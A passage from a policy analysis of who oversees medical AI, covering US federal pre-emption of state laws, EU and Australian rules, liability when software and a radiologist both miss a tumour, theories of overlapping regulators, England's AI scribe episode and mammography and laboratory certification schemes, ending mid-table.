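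The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and the conditions that states set when they buy AI. Under that last exception, an American state could impose requirements on its suppliers like those in Western Australia. Chatbots are a harder case because the same company often builds the model and runs the service. A state duty to detect suicidal users could count as a rule for a deployer, which the act would preserve, or as an obligation on a developer, which it might block.

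### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Her revised bill would also let the government order a developer to correct or pause a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

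If federal law sets only a floor, somebody must decide whether a state's law is more protective, and Broadband Breakfast lists this among the unsettled questions. The arithmetic left out this difficulty because it put every rule on one scale. If federal law required an audit every two years with published results, and a state required one every year but kept the results confidential, neither law would clearly be stricter. Congress could leave such comparisons to the courts or give them to an agency, but an agency whose leaders opposed state regulation could then restore the ceiling by finding that state laws were not more protective.

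In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Hashim expected Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with narrower pre-emption. But Londono pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill must survive a possible presidential veto. On Hashim's early count, Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The president therefore has considerable influence over the bill's terms, including pre-emption.

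No federal law currently sets a general limit on state AI laws. The preemption clause in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 remains the main federal limit on what states can require of medical AI products.

### A ceiling for health care or room for the states

Thomason and colleagues want Congress to pre-empt state rules on health care AI and improve FDA oversight, as it did for medical devices in 1976. They reject the blanket ban of 2025 and propose a pre-emption clause limited to health care. States would keep their authority over how doctors and hospitals use the products.

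They argue that a product is as safe in one state as in another, so states have no local reason to set different standards for it. They compare separate state standards to letting each state choose which side of the road to drive on. Separate rules also cost a small company, or a doctor who builds a tool, proportionately more than a large corporation. And developers may stay away from strict states, so patients there would lose access to their products. One co-author, Larry Bucshon, is a former congressman who now works at the law firm Holland & Knight.

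The claim that products are equally safe everywhere is weaker for AI than for pacemakers, since the same software can work well in one hospital and badly in another. But this variation gives little support to state product rules, because it is between hospitals rather than states. It supports rules that require each hospital to test or monitor the software it uses, and Thomason and colleagues would leave those rules to the states.

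A rule about use can easily become a rule about the product, though. A state might forbid hospitals to use software unless its developer has published its accuracy for different ethnic groups. That rule formally regulates hospitals, but any developer that wanted to sell to them would have to comply. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that California could not avoid federal pre-emption of its slaughterhouse rules by framing them as a ban on sales. A court could treat the hospital rule the same way.

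The ceiling's scope is a bigger problem. Thomason and colleagues would apply it to AI "used in health care", a wider category than devices. They also want more safe harbours like those of the Cures Act. If Congress did both, some software would be exempt from federal review and protected from state product rules, which would repeat the 2025 ban on a smaller scale. They themselves say existing exclusions leave whole classes of health AI arguably unregulated by the FDA.

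In *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*, Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026) write that federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects patients, and that states have begun to fill the gap. They question the legal basis of the executive order, which "purports to undo most state legislation", and weigh the merits of letting states experiment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises the general argument for experiment, which is that trying out different policies is worth more than uniformity when a technology changes quickly. States also already regulate many of the sectors where people use AI.

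States have copied one another's laws, as this argument predicts, but not because they had evidence that the laws worked. Colorado and Maine copied Illinois's approach to AI in therapy less than a year after it took effect, too soon to know whether it had protected patients. The states have not agreed on common ways to measure results, so legislators elsewhere would have little to compare. Connecticut has asked its officials to study a regulatory sandbox that several states would recognise, which might give developers some uniformity without a federal ceiling on state rules.

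The history of device regulation supports a narrow version of the proposal by Thomason and colleagues. In 1976 Congress displaced California's approval scheme for the devices it was bringing under federal regulation, and the Supreme Court later applied that ceiling in full only where the FDA had examined the particular device. A ceiling on medical AI that covered only software the FDA had reviewed would give developers one standard for those products, and states could still regulate everything else. It would also give companies a reason to seek review, since an FDA decision would protect them from 50 sets of state rules.

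### Limits on lower-level law in Europe and Australia

European Union law sets a floor for some medical products and a ceiling for others. The EU treaties make the rules on blood and organs a floor, so member states may keep or adopt stricter ones. The 2017 regulation on medical devices is mostly a ceiling, so a member state may not restrict the sale of a compliant device unless the regulation allows the restriction.

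The AI Act also largely prevents member states from setting stricter rules. Its preamble says that they may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises them to. The exceptions include laws that are more favourable to workers and stricter limits on facial recognition. A member state seeking a stricter rule on other grounds can sometimes ask the Commission for permission under Article 114 of the treaty. To introduce a new rule, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that country. This exemption resembles the one California sought from the FDA but is narrower.

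Member states have more freedom to regulate medical care. Italy's 2025 AI law leaves final decisions on diagnosis and treatment to doctors and gives patients the right to know when AI is in use. Member states can base such rules on their responsibility for organising care, but the rules may be harder to defend if a court sees them as restricting the use of a certified product. Such conflicts could arise even before August 2028, when the AI Act's own requirements for medical devices start to apply.

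In Australia, section 109 of the Constitution makes a state law invalid to the extent that it is inconsistent with a valid Commonwealth law. Courts look for a direct conflict, or for a sign that the Commonwealth meant its law to be the only one on the subject. The Commonwealth Parliament can therefore set a minimum standard that states can add to, by stating that state laws may operate alongside its own. It can block stricter state rules only where it has the power to legislate, and it has no general power over health.

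Commonwealth law can still limit medical practice indirectly. Victoria lets doctors help some terminally ill patients end their lives, but a Commonwealth offence forbids giving information about suicide methods by phone or internet. In 2023 the Federal Court held that the offence covers assisted dying and overrides Victorian law to that extent, so doctors risk prosecution if they give such advice in a video consultation. Neither parliament had written its law with the other's in mind. Medical AI also reaches many patients online, where the Commonwealth has clear power to legislate, so Commonwealth law could override a state's rules for it in the same way.

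## Who pays when a patient is harmed

If no authority prevents or corrects a fault in medical AI, a patient injured by it can still go to court. Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, is therefore the backstop for regulation. A court does not need an incident report and can hear cases about software that no device authority regulates, but it acts only after an injury and only if somebody sues.

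Patients can bring two main kinds of claim. A malpractice claim alleges that a doctor or hospital gave care below the standard of a competent professional. In all three systems, the lower level of government makes most malpractice law. A product liability claim alleges that a defective product caused the harm. American states also make product liability law, but federal device law limits it. Australia has a national statute, and the EU sets rules that member states write into their own law.

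### A tumour that the software and the doctor both miss

Suppose a retired woman has a chest scan. The hospital's software, lawfully sold as a medical device, marks nothing. The radiologist notices a faint shadow, sees that the software has not marked it, and reports the scan as normal. Ten months later she has lung cancer that has spread. Prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of a cure, and her chance is now 15%.

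| System | Whom she can sue | What she must prove | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The radiologist, and often the hospital | Care below the standard, which caused the harm | The hospital |
| United States | The developer, unless federal law bars the claim | A defect in the design or warnings, which caused the harm | The developer, which must hand over relevant documents before trial |
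| Australia | The hospital or the radiologist | Negligence, under common law and state or territory statute | The hospital |
| Australia | The developer, or the importer if the developer is overseas | A safety defect, which caused the harm | The developer, perhaps abroad |
| European Union | The hospital or the radiologist, depending on national law | Usually fault, which caused the harm | The hospital |
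| European Union | The developer, or the importer if the developer is outside the Union | A defect, which caused the harm; new rules make this easier to prove | The developer, which a court can order to disclose it |

She also has to show that the mistake changed what happened to her. Courts usually ask whether the patient would more probably than not have avoided the harm. With a 40% chance of a cure she would probably not have recovered anyway, so she could lose even if the radiologist was plainly careless. Some American states, including Massachusetts, compensate patients for the lost chance. If her full loss is $1.2 million and her chance of a cure fell from 40% to 15%, she could receive 25% of the loss, or $300,000. In Texas she would receive nothing. Australia's High Court rejected claims for a lost chance of a better medical outcome in 2010. French courts allow such claims, while German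 courts generally do not but presume that a gross error caused the harm.

Proving that the software was defective is harder still, because no scan reader finds every tumour. If the developer said that its product finds 90% of tumours of this size, and it does, the patient's tumour may be among the 10% it misses. She would need to show, for instance, that the software performed worse on this hospital's scanners and that the developer gave no warning. Showing worse performance would take results from many patients, and she has only her own.

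### Claims under American state law

In an American malpractice case, each side hires medical experts and a jury of laypeople usually decides between them. Many states limit how much the patient can collect by capping damages for pain and suffering. Radiology Business' *Radiologist dodges $5M malpractice verdict* (2026) describes a case that did not involve AI, in which a state cap protected a Toledo radiologist from a $5 million jury award over a missed blood clot.

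A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, but many American radiologists work for independent groups rather than the hospital. The hospital may also be liable for its own mistakes. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) include negligent implementation and oversight of AI among these mistakes in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for a surgeons' society. A hospital could face this claim if it never tested the software on its own patients. Its position would be worse if it tested the software, got a poor result and kept using it, which gives a cautious hospital lawyer a reason to prefer having no written test results. Many states reduce this problem by keeping some internal quality reviews out of court.

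To sue the developer under strict product liability, the patient must first persuade the court that software is a "product". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (August 2026), a survey of state liability law, explains that many courts have limited product liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and have treated software as a service or as a way of distributing ideas, which the First Amendment protects. Some courts now accept software as a product if the developer designed it, mass-marketed it and controlled the feature that caused the harm.

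In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot's conversations with a child, the court allowed claims about the program's design, such as its lack of age checks, but dismissed parts of the claim that rested on what the chatbot had expressed. It also allowed claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. The newer reasoning applies fairly well to a program that reads scans, because the developer sells hospitals the same program and controls how it works. A program that writes medical advice would be a harder case, because the fault may lie entirely in what it writes.

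Federal device law can also block a patient's claim, but under *Riegel* this protection mainly covers devices with full premarket approval, so it probably would not block a claim over a scan reader with 510(k) clearance. The developer of a simple AI scribe cannot use this defence because the scribe is not a device.

Other federal statutes can displace some state-law claims against insurers. The Congressional Research Service describes two cases in which patients alleged that Medicare Advantage plans, private insurers that provide Medicare benefits, had used an unreliable AI model to refuse care. The courts held that Medicare law displaced the patients' claims under state consumer protection law, but not others, such as breach of contract. In a similar case against a private insurer, the court let the state consumer protection claims proceed, although the insurer argued that a federal law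 on employee benefits displaced them.

### Contracts between developers and hospitals

Hospitals and developers also divide the cost of mistakes by contract. Thomason and colleagues write that limited indemnities in AI contracts leave most of the legal risk with the hospital or clinician. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. The patient did not sign the contract, so she can still sue the developer, but if the hospital pays her, the contract determines how much it can recover from the developer. If the hospital paid $300,000 and the contract limited the developer's liability to a year's fees of $50,000, the hospital would bear at least $250,000 itself, even if the software was mainly at fault.

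A large hospital group can negotiate better contract terms with a developer than a rural hospital can. These terms also affect safety, because only the developer can retrain the model, and it may pay little for the model's errors. Thomason and colleagues add that private contracts and lawsuits do not help hospitals or the FDA systematically identify the causes of errors.

### Australia's state insurers and national consumer law

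In *When Machines Malpractice*, Usback (2025) expects Australian hospitals and clinicians to remain primarily answerable for AI-assisted care. They owe patients a duty of care whether or not they use AI, and a hospital is liable for its staff's negligence. A breach of that duty is harder to prove. Under the states' civil liability statutes, doctors can generally defend a decision by showing that their peers widely accepted it as competent practice, but peers have not yet settled how to use AI. Usback thinks a clinician may not be negligent if no reasonable clinician could have detected the software's error. That argument would be weak for the radiologist in the example, who had seen the shadow.

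Claims against developers usually fall under the Australian Consumer Law, which makes manufacturers liable for goods with safety defects without proof of negligence. Its definition of goods includes computer software, but it is less clear whether a hospital that subscribes to an online service has received goods. Usback considers it a shortfall that the law does not explicitly address healthcare AI, and suggests that AI suppliers should indemnify hospitals and carry insurance in the meantime.

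Australian states usually pay for a public hospital's mistakes because they insure their own hospitals. Victoria does this through the Victorian Managed Insurance Authority. Private doctors buy their own cover, and the Commonwealth reimburses their insurers for half of the amount by which a claim exceeds $500,000. A state may therefore pay for the failure of software that the Commonwealth allowed on the market. This gives the state a financial reason to check what its hospitals buy. A state insurer also sees claims from many hospitals and might notice a pattern that no single hospital could, though often years after the injuries.

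### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The EU's old product liability rules date from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether they covered software. The Product Liability Directive adopted in 2024 names software and AI as products. A developer is liable for a defect even if the developer was careful. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a developer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software. A hospital can count as the manufacturer of a tool it develops, but not of one it merely uses.

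The directive also makes it easier for the patient to get evidence. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it holds in a form she can understand. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the developer proves otherwise. This helps a patient who cannot explain the model's internal workings, but the developer can still argue that the software missed no more tumours than promised.

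Unlike a regulation, a directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found late in the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four of 27. Others may have followed, since Slovakia and the Netherlands also expected to pass theirs in the autumn. Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

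If a country misses the deadline to pass the directive into law, a patient there cannot enforce it directly against a private developer. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so hospitals will keep using software covered by the old rules for years.

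Member states generally may not make their rules stricter or weaker than the directive's, but some differences remain. Developers can usually avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but Finland does not allow this defence. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden propose an easier test for the presumptions, which may conflict with the directive.

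### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

The directive does not help a patient who sues a hospital or doctor for negligence. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault in the use or development of AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume in some cases that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

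*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act regulates companies and gives an injured patient no right to compensation.

National law therefore decides the claim against the radiologist. In Germany the patient generally has to prove the error, and the court usually relies on an independent court-appointed expert. The legal part of *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that doctors have no settled professional standard for using AI and do not guarantee patients against technical faults in a device, so the patient would have to show that the radiologist was careless.

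### Few decided cases

Courts have decided very little about medical AI. The suits that the Congressional Research Service surveyed were generally at an early stage, and none had produced a ruling on liability. The nearest precedents concern ordinary software. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court revived a claim against Cerner, which supplies health-record software, over a default setting that had allegedly delayed the monitoring of a patient's oxygen. Many malpractice cases settle privately, and a patient may never learn that software read her scan.

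Researchers have used mock cases to predict what courts might do. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues randomly assigned people to read one of four versions of a story in which a cancer patient is harmed. The AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

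| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting its advice similarly. The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely on medical experts. But these doctors came from only four academic hospitals, and no participant heard from lawyers or expert witnesses. Choosing a chemotherapy dose also differs from missing a shadow on an image. The results suggest that the radiologist's agreement with the software might count in his favour, though they cannot show by how much.

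In another mock trial, AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. According to AJMC's *AI in Radiology* (2026), jurors were more sympathetic if the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once.

### Whether clinicians pay by default

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only advises. The cost of lawsuits also tends to make the professional the target. Suppose that the woman's claim is worth $300,000, and that her American lawyer takes a third of any award and pays the costs of the case. Suing the developer as well would improve her chance of winning, but she could not collect twice for the same loss.

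| Case | Chance of winning | Lawyer's expected fee | Costs | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the radiologist | 50% | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Against the radiologist and the developer | 60% | $60,000 | $120,000 | −$60,000 |
| Against the radiologist, if a state cap halves the award | 50% | $25,000 | $40,000 | −$15,000 |

The lawyer would sue only the radiologist, because software experts and trade-secret disputes cost more than they add. With the cap, no lawyer would take the case on these terms, and the backstop would fail. In Australia and much of Europe, a patient who sues the developer and loses usually also has to pay part of the developer's legal costs.

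The clinician is the most likely target of a claim, but an insurer, a hospital or an Australian state normally pays. The clinician still faces the stress of the case and perhaps a complaint to a licensing board. The new directive may shift some claims in Europe towards developers, because it lowers the cost of getting evidence from them.

### Whether the final decision-maker should be responsible

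The argument for holding clinicians responsible is that they make the final decision. The radiologist saw the shadow and could have ordered another scan, whereas the developer knew nothing about this patient. A claim against the radiologist is also simpler, because another radiologist can judge from the scan whether a competent colleague would have acted on it. And if doctors could escape liability by blaming the software, they would have less reason to check it.

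*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 article, argues that a doctor is not automatically negligent for declining to defer to a system that outperforms the average doctor. The legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, and many AI systems are hard to interpret.

The argument for holding doctors responsible is weaker when they could not have detected the mistake. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that over-reliance on surgical AI can undermine the critical oversight surgeons are supposed to provide. If juries also judge doctors more harshly for rejecting the software's advice, liability may discourage the independent judgement that justifies holding them responsible. The radiologist's doubt about the shadow was useful, but agreeing with the software was safer for him.

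Under a better rule, whoever could have prevented the particular error would be liable. The radiologist should be liable for failing to investigate a shadow that most colleagues would have investigated, the hospital for a badly chosen alert setting, and the developer for a model that fails on a common type of scanner. Applying this rule requires evidence about the model, so disclosure matters even in a claim against a doctor.

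Denmark, Finland and Sweden avoid much of this dispute through patient insurance, which compensates many avoidable injuries without a finding of fault and also covers faulty medical equipment. The patient does not have to prove whether the doctor or the software made the mistake. But she might receive nothing there either if a good specialist would also have missed the tumour and the software worked as promised.

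## Whether a single authority would do better

One way to close a gap between two authorities is to merge them. Scholars of government have debated for more than half a century, mostly in areas such as pollution, food and defence, whether a second regulator makes failure more or less likely.

### Why several regulators may do less than one

In 2003 the American law professor William Buzbee argued in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* that regulators who share a problem do too little about it. He contrasted them with herders, who overgraze a shared pasture because each gains the full value of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. An agency that acts pays for the staff and the lawsuits and angers the industry, while others may share the credit. If it stays out, it can point to all the others that could have acted. Campaigners don't know whom to press, so no agency comes under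 much pressure. Buzbee used the theory to explain weak responses to urban sprawl and climate change, which many authorities could tackle in part but none clearly had to.

Buzbee's theory is about one of the four things an authority needs, a reason to act. It fits Utah's prescription pilot fairly well, because the FDA left Doctronic's software to a state office that was already supervising it.

### Why overlap may catch mistakes

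The political scientist Martin Landau argued nearly the reverse in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opened with an emergency landing in which something had gone wrong with his aircraft's rudder and the pilot used other features of the plane to land safely. Spare parts look wasteful on an ordinary day, but they make airliners reliable. Landau thought reformers who stripped duplication out of government were removing the same protection. He added that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

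In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) gave the example of Chrysler, which got rid of its stock of parts to save money. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike.

Hollander (2010), in *Rethinking Overlap and Duplication*, found that Australian policy makers imposed artificial divisions on a complicated subject and removed important failsafe mechanisms when they tried to end duplication between levels of government in assessing projects that might damage the environment.

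Buzbee and Landau can both be right, because "two authorities" can mean several things. Suppose a competent authority working alone would find and correct a given software fault 60% of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance that somebody corrects the fault |
|---|---|
| One authority | 60% |
| Two authorities, and either can act alone | 84% |
| Two authorities, and each must do its part | 36% |
| Two authorities, either can act alone, but each relies on the other and its own chance falls to 30% | 51% |

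Suppose a single authority has a 60% chance of correcting a fault in an AI system. If two authorities each have that chance independently and either can act alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, which is the case Landau had in mind. If one authority learns of the fault and only the other can order a recall, both must succeed, and the chance falls to 36%. In Buzbee's commons, each authority does less because the other might act, and if each one's own chance drops to 30%, the combined chance is 51%. With these numbers, overlap beats a single authority as long as each of the two keeps its own chance of success above about 37%.

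The 84% figure also holds only if the two authorities fail independently. If both wait for the same developer to report the fault, then when one misses it, the other usually will too, and the second authority adds little.

In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), Michael Ting used a formal model in which agencies choose how hard to work. He found that a second agency can help a government whose agencies do not share its aims, but that several agencies may achieve less than one if each leaves the work to the others.

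### Why a merger may only move the problem

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, object to the word "redundancy" because it covers very different arrangements. Two American agencies enforce competition law, and either could probably do it alone. Responsibility for food safety is split among 15 federal agencies. Land managers and border police have separate missions but must cooperate along the border. A power line across federal land may need several agencies' consent, so any of them can block it.

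Medical AI mostly resembles food safety. The FDA can't discipline a hospital for ignoring a bad test result, and a state health department can't recall the software. Neither authority can fill in for the other, so dividing oversight this way brings few of the benefits that Landau described.

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies would solve the problem. Legislators rarely agree to it, since committees, officials and interest groups all defend the existing arrangement. When Congress merged more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001, disputes over who investigated drug trafficking continued inside and around the new department. A merger can turn a problem between agencies into a problem within one, and it removes the backup that a second agency provides. Freeman and Rossi prefer tools such as a duty to consult, written agreements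 and joint rules. But signing agreements is evidently not enough, since Congress's auditors still found "ineffective coordination" in food safety in 2008, despite dozens of such agreements in that field.

Freeman and Rossi wrote about federal agencies, which mostly answer to one president. Nobody has the same authority over both the FDA and a state medical board, or over both the TGA and a state hospital system, so coordination between levels of government has to rely on law, money or voluntary agreement.

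### England's device regulator and health service

England is a useful comparison because the UK government is responsible for health there, with no regional government sharing the job. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services. In England, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and general practices, and NHS England runs the health service. All three are national bodies under the same ministers and Parliament. Hospitals belong to NHS trusts, public organisations with their own boards.

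In spring 2025 NHS England encouraged doctors to use AI scribes. Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software* reports that by 9 June NHS England was writing to warn that non-compliant products were already widely used in clinical practice. According to a summary by SSLMCs, which represents general practitioners in Surrey and Sussex, any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I status, the lowest class of medical device. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025) quotes NHS England as saying that liability for a non-compliant scribe would fall on the local trust, the practice or "individual clinicians".

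Few suppliers could show that they complied. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports that a market search in the first half of November 2025 found 118 scribes. Nine claimed Class I status, and the researchers could find only six of those on the MHRA's register. NHS England meanwhile set up a registry of suppliers and made Class I status a condition of entry, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*. It published the registry in January 2026. The condition did not test whether suppliers complied, because Class I manufacturers declare their own compliance.

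Six months later the device regulator took a different view. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a device if its developer intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest billing and record codes for a clinician to check. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. The MHRA's examples include two scribes with identical functions, only one of which is a device, because its developer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

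For more than a year, England's health service had demanded a device status that its device regulator decided many of the products did not need. The confusion also reached Australia, where in 2025 The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* treated the NHS position as a possible model for the country.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* raises an objection already made in Australia, that an AI scribe selects what is important. It adds that the law may treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. The college expects clinicians and trusts to bear more of the responsibility for errors. Doctors also object that they have no training in judging such products, according to the BMJ's *AI scribes*.

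### What falls to English hospitals

The MHRA and NHS England sent trusts a joint letter on the day the guidance came out. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) asks boards to make sure that staff check the scribe's output, that somebody reviews updates that might make the product a medical device, and that contracts let the trust audit performance. NHS England's more detailed *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells trusts to monitor accuracy with data they collect independently of the manufacturer, and to check that the product works for patients with different accents. NHS England checks only that suppliers have completed the paperwork for its registry, and it endorses none of them.

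The trust therefore does the testing, much as an American hospital does, but it has one advantage. England's clinical safety standards apply to health software whether or not the software is a device. The supplier must document its product's hazards, and the trust must write its own safety case and hazard log before use. An Australian or American clinic that buys an excluded scribe generally has no such duty. The quality of the trust's safety case depends on its staff, though, and nobody outside the trust has to approve it.

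Approved hospital AI has run into similar limits. A University College London team studied a £21 million NHS England programme to bring AI for chest scans to 66 trusts. Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned, and by June 2025, 18 months after the target date, 23 trusts were still not using the tools. Staff were short of time, and the hospitals' computer systems were old and differed from one another, problems that national money and a national plan did not solve. Reporting is also weak, because clinicians in England may report device faults to the MHRA but no general law requires them to.

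The MHRA set up a National Commission on healthcare AI regulation, which asked for evidence in late 2025. Of 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have a complaint, so the share is weak evidence of general opinion. The commission's final report, published on 10 September 2026, recommended continuous monitoring in real use, public safety information and tougher powers, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. It also recommended staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to British learner drivers' L-plates. The government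 and the MHRA still had to decide what to adopt.

### How much the English case proves

England has much the same gaps as Australia and the United States. AI scribes are excluded from product regulation, local testing varies with local skill, and clinicians are not required to send reports. These gaps can therefore appear without a division between levels of government. In England, dividing the work between a product regulator and a health service was enough to produce them.

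The comparison can't show that dividing responsibility between national and regional authorities does no harm. England is one country, and the scribe case covers little more than a year. The gaps in England's oversight are also only partly independent evidence, because British law still takes its definition of a medical device from an old European directive, which came from a divided system. Most importantly, nobody has compared how many patients scribes injure in England and elsewhere.

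Contradictions do seem easier to correct in England. A senior official from each body signed one letter, and every trust had the same answer that day. No pair of officials could do this for American hospitals. But as Landau would have predicted, a single answer also has a drawback. After the MHRA decided that summarising scribes were not devices, the health service stopped requiring them to have Class I status, and there was no state government to keep a stricter rule.

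### Certifying mammography clinics

In three older fields, governments kept responsibility divided between national and regional authorities and closed much of the gap in oversight. One is mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast. In the 1980s, image quality varied widely between American clinics. Some states inspected the clinics and others did not, and accreditation by the American College of Radiology was voluntary.

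In 1992 Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act, which links federal and state authorities in a single chain of responsibility. Since October 1994, clinics have needed a certificate to perform mammography lawfully, except those of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has its own scheme.

1. The FDA sets national standards for equipment, staff and records.
2. The clinic sends sample images to an accreditation body that the FDA has approved. This may be the College of Radiology or a state.
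3. The FDA, or one of a few states that it has authorised, issues a certificate for up to three years.
4. An inspector visits every year. Most inspectors are state employees whom the FDA has trained and whose work it pays for under contract, and most clinics pay an inspection fee.
5. A clinic that does not correct serious faults can lose its certificate and must then stop.

Inspectors can measure much of what they look for. For example, they check images of a "phantom", a plastic block containing fibres, specks and lumps that imitate signs of cancer, and count how many are visible. A clinic passes this test if it reaches the minimum score. The Act also sets minimum standards, which states can exceed.

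Congress's auditors reported in the 1990s that about 11% of the clinics tested before the Act failed image-quality tests, compared with about 2% afterwards. Inspectors found significant violations at about 26% of clinics in the first annual inspections and about 10% in the second. The Act probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, since many clinics had already joined the voluntary scheme and there was no comparison group.

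The Act does less to regulate what happens after the clinic takes the image. Clinics must follow up suspicious results and compare them with biopsies, but the Act sets no minimum cancer detection rate, and radiologists differ considerably in how many cancers they find. Regulators standardised image quality because they can test it with a plastic block, but they set few rules for radiologists' judgement.

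### Certifying laboratories, with exempt states

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, after newspapers reported that laboratories were misreading cervical smears because staff had to rush through too many slides. Nearly every laboratory that tests human samples for medical care now needs a federal certificate. CMS, the Medicare agency, administers the scheme, and the FDA sorts tests by complexity. Laboratories that do only the simplest tests are exempt from routine inspection. A state agency or private accreditor inspects the rest every two years, and laboratory fees fund the scheme.

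The most useful tool is proficiency testing. An approved organisation sends the laboratory five samples, typically three times a year, and knows what each one contains. The staff must treat them like patients' samples and may not ask another laboratory for the answer. For most tests, the pass mark is 80%. A laboratory that fails repeatedly may have to stop performing that test.

A state can take over laboratory oversight if CMS finds that its licensing rules are at least as strict as the federal ones. CMS then exempts the laboratories that the state licenses. Washington has such an exemption, and so does New York for laboratories outside doctors' offices. Exempt laboratories are under one authority, but CMS keeps checking that authority's work and can withdraw the exemption. Landau would have recognised this as a form of overlap.

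The results for laboratories are more mixed than for mammography. In 2006 Congress's auditors found that CMS could not tell how good American laboratories were, partly because inspectors in different states recorded serious problems at very different rates despite working to the same federal standard. The share of hospital laboratories failing proficiency tests had also risen in the preceding years.

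### One register of Australian practitioners

Each Australian state and territory used to register its own health professionals. More than 85 boards worked under 66 separate Acts, and a nurse who moved from Sydney to Brisbane had to register again. The Commonwealth lacked the constitutional power to replace the boards by itself, so in 2008 the nine governments agreed that the states and territories would keep their legal authority but use it to enact the same law. The national register opened on 1 July 2010 with ten professions, and Western Australia joined that October.

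A practitioner now registers once and may work anywhere in the country. If a board restricts a surgeon's practice, the restriction applies in every state and normally appears on a public register that any hospital can search. Registration fees pay for the scheme. Ministers from all the governments must approve amendments to the law, which keeps it uniform but slow to change.

The register's launch went badly. Delays and errors left some practitioners with lapsed registrations, and a Senate committee held an inquiry in 2011. It is hard to measure whether patients are safer, because the old boards' separate records give no good baseline. But the register clearly removed one way of losing information, since a hospital no longer has to ask eight sets of boards about an applicant.

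### What medical AI lacks

| | Mammography | Laboratories | Practitioners | AI in hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what needs permission | The clinic | The laboratory | The person | The product, if it is a device |
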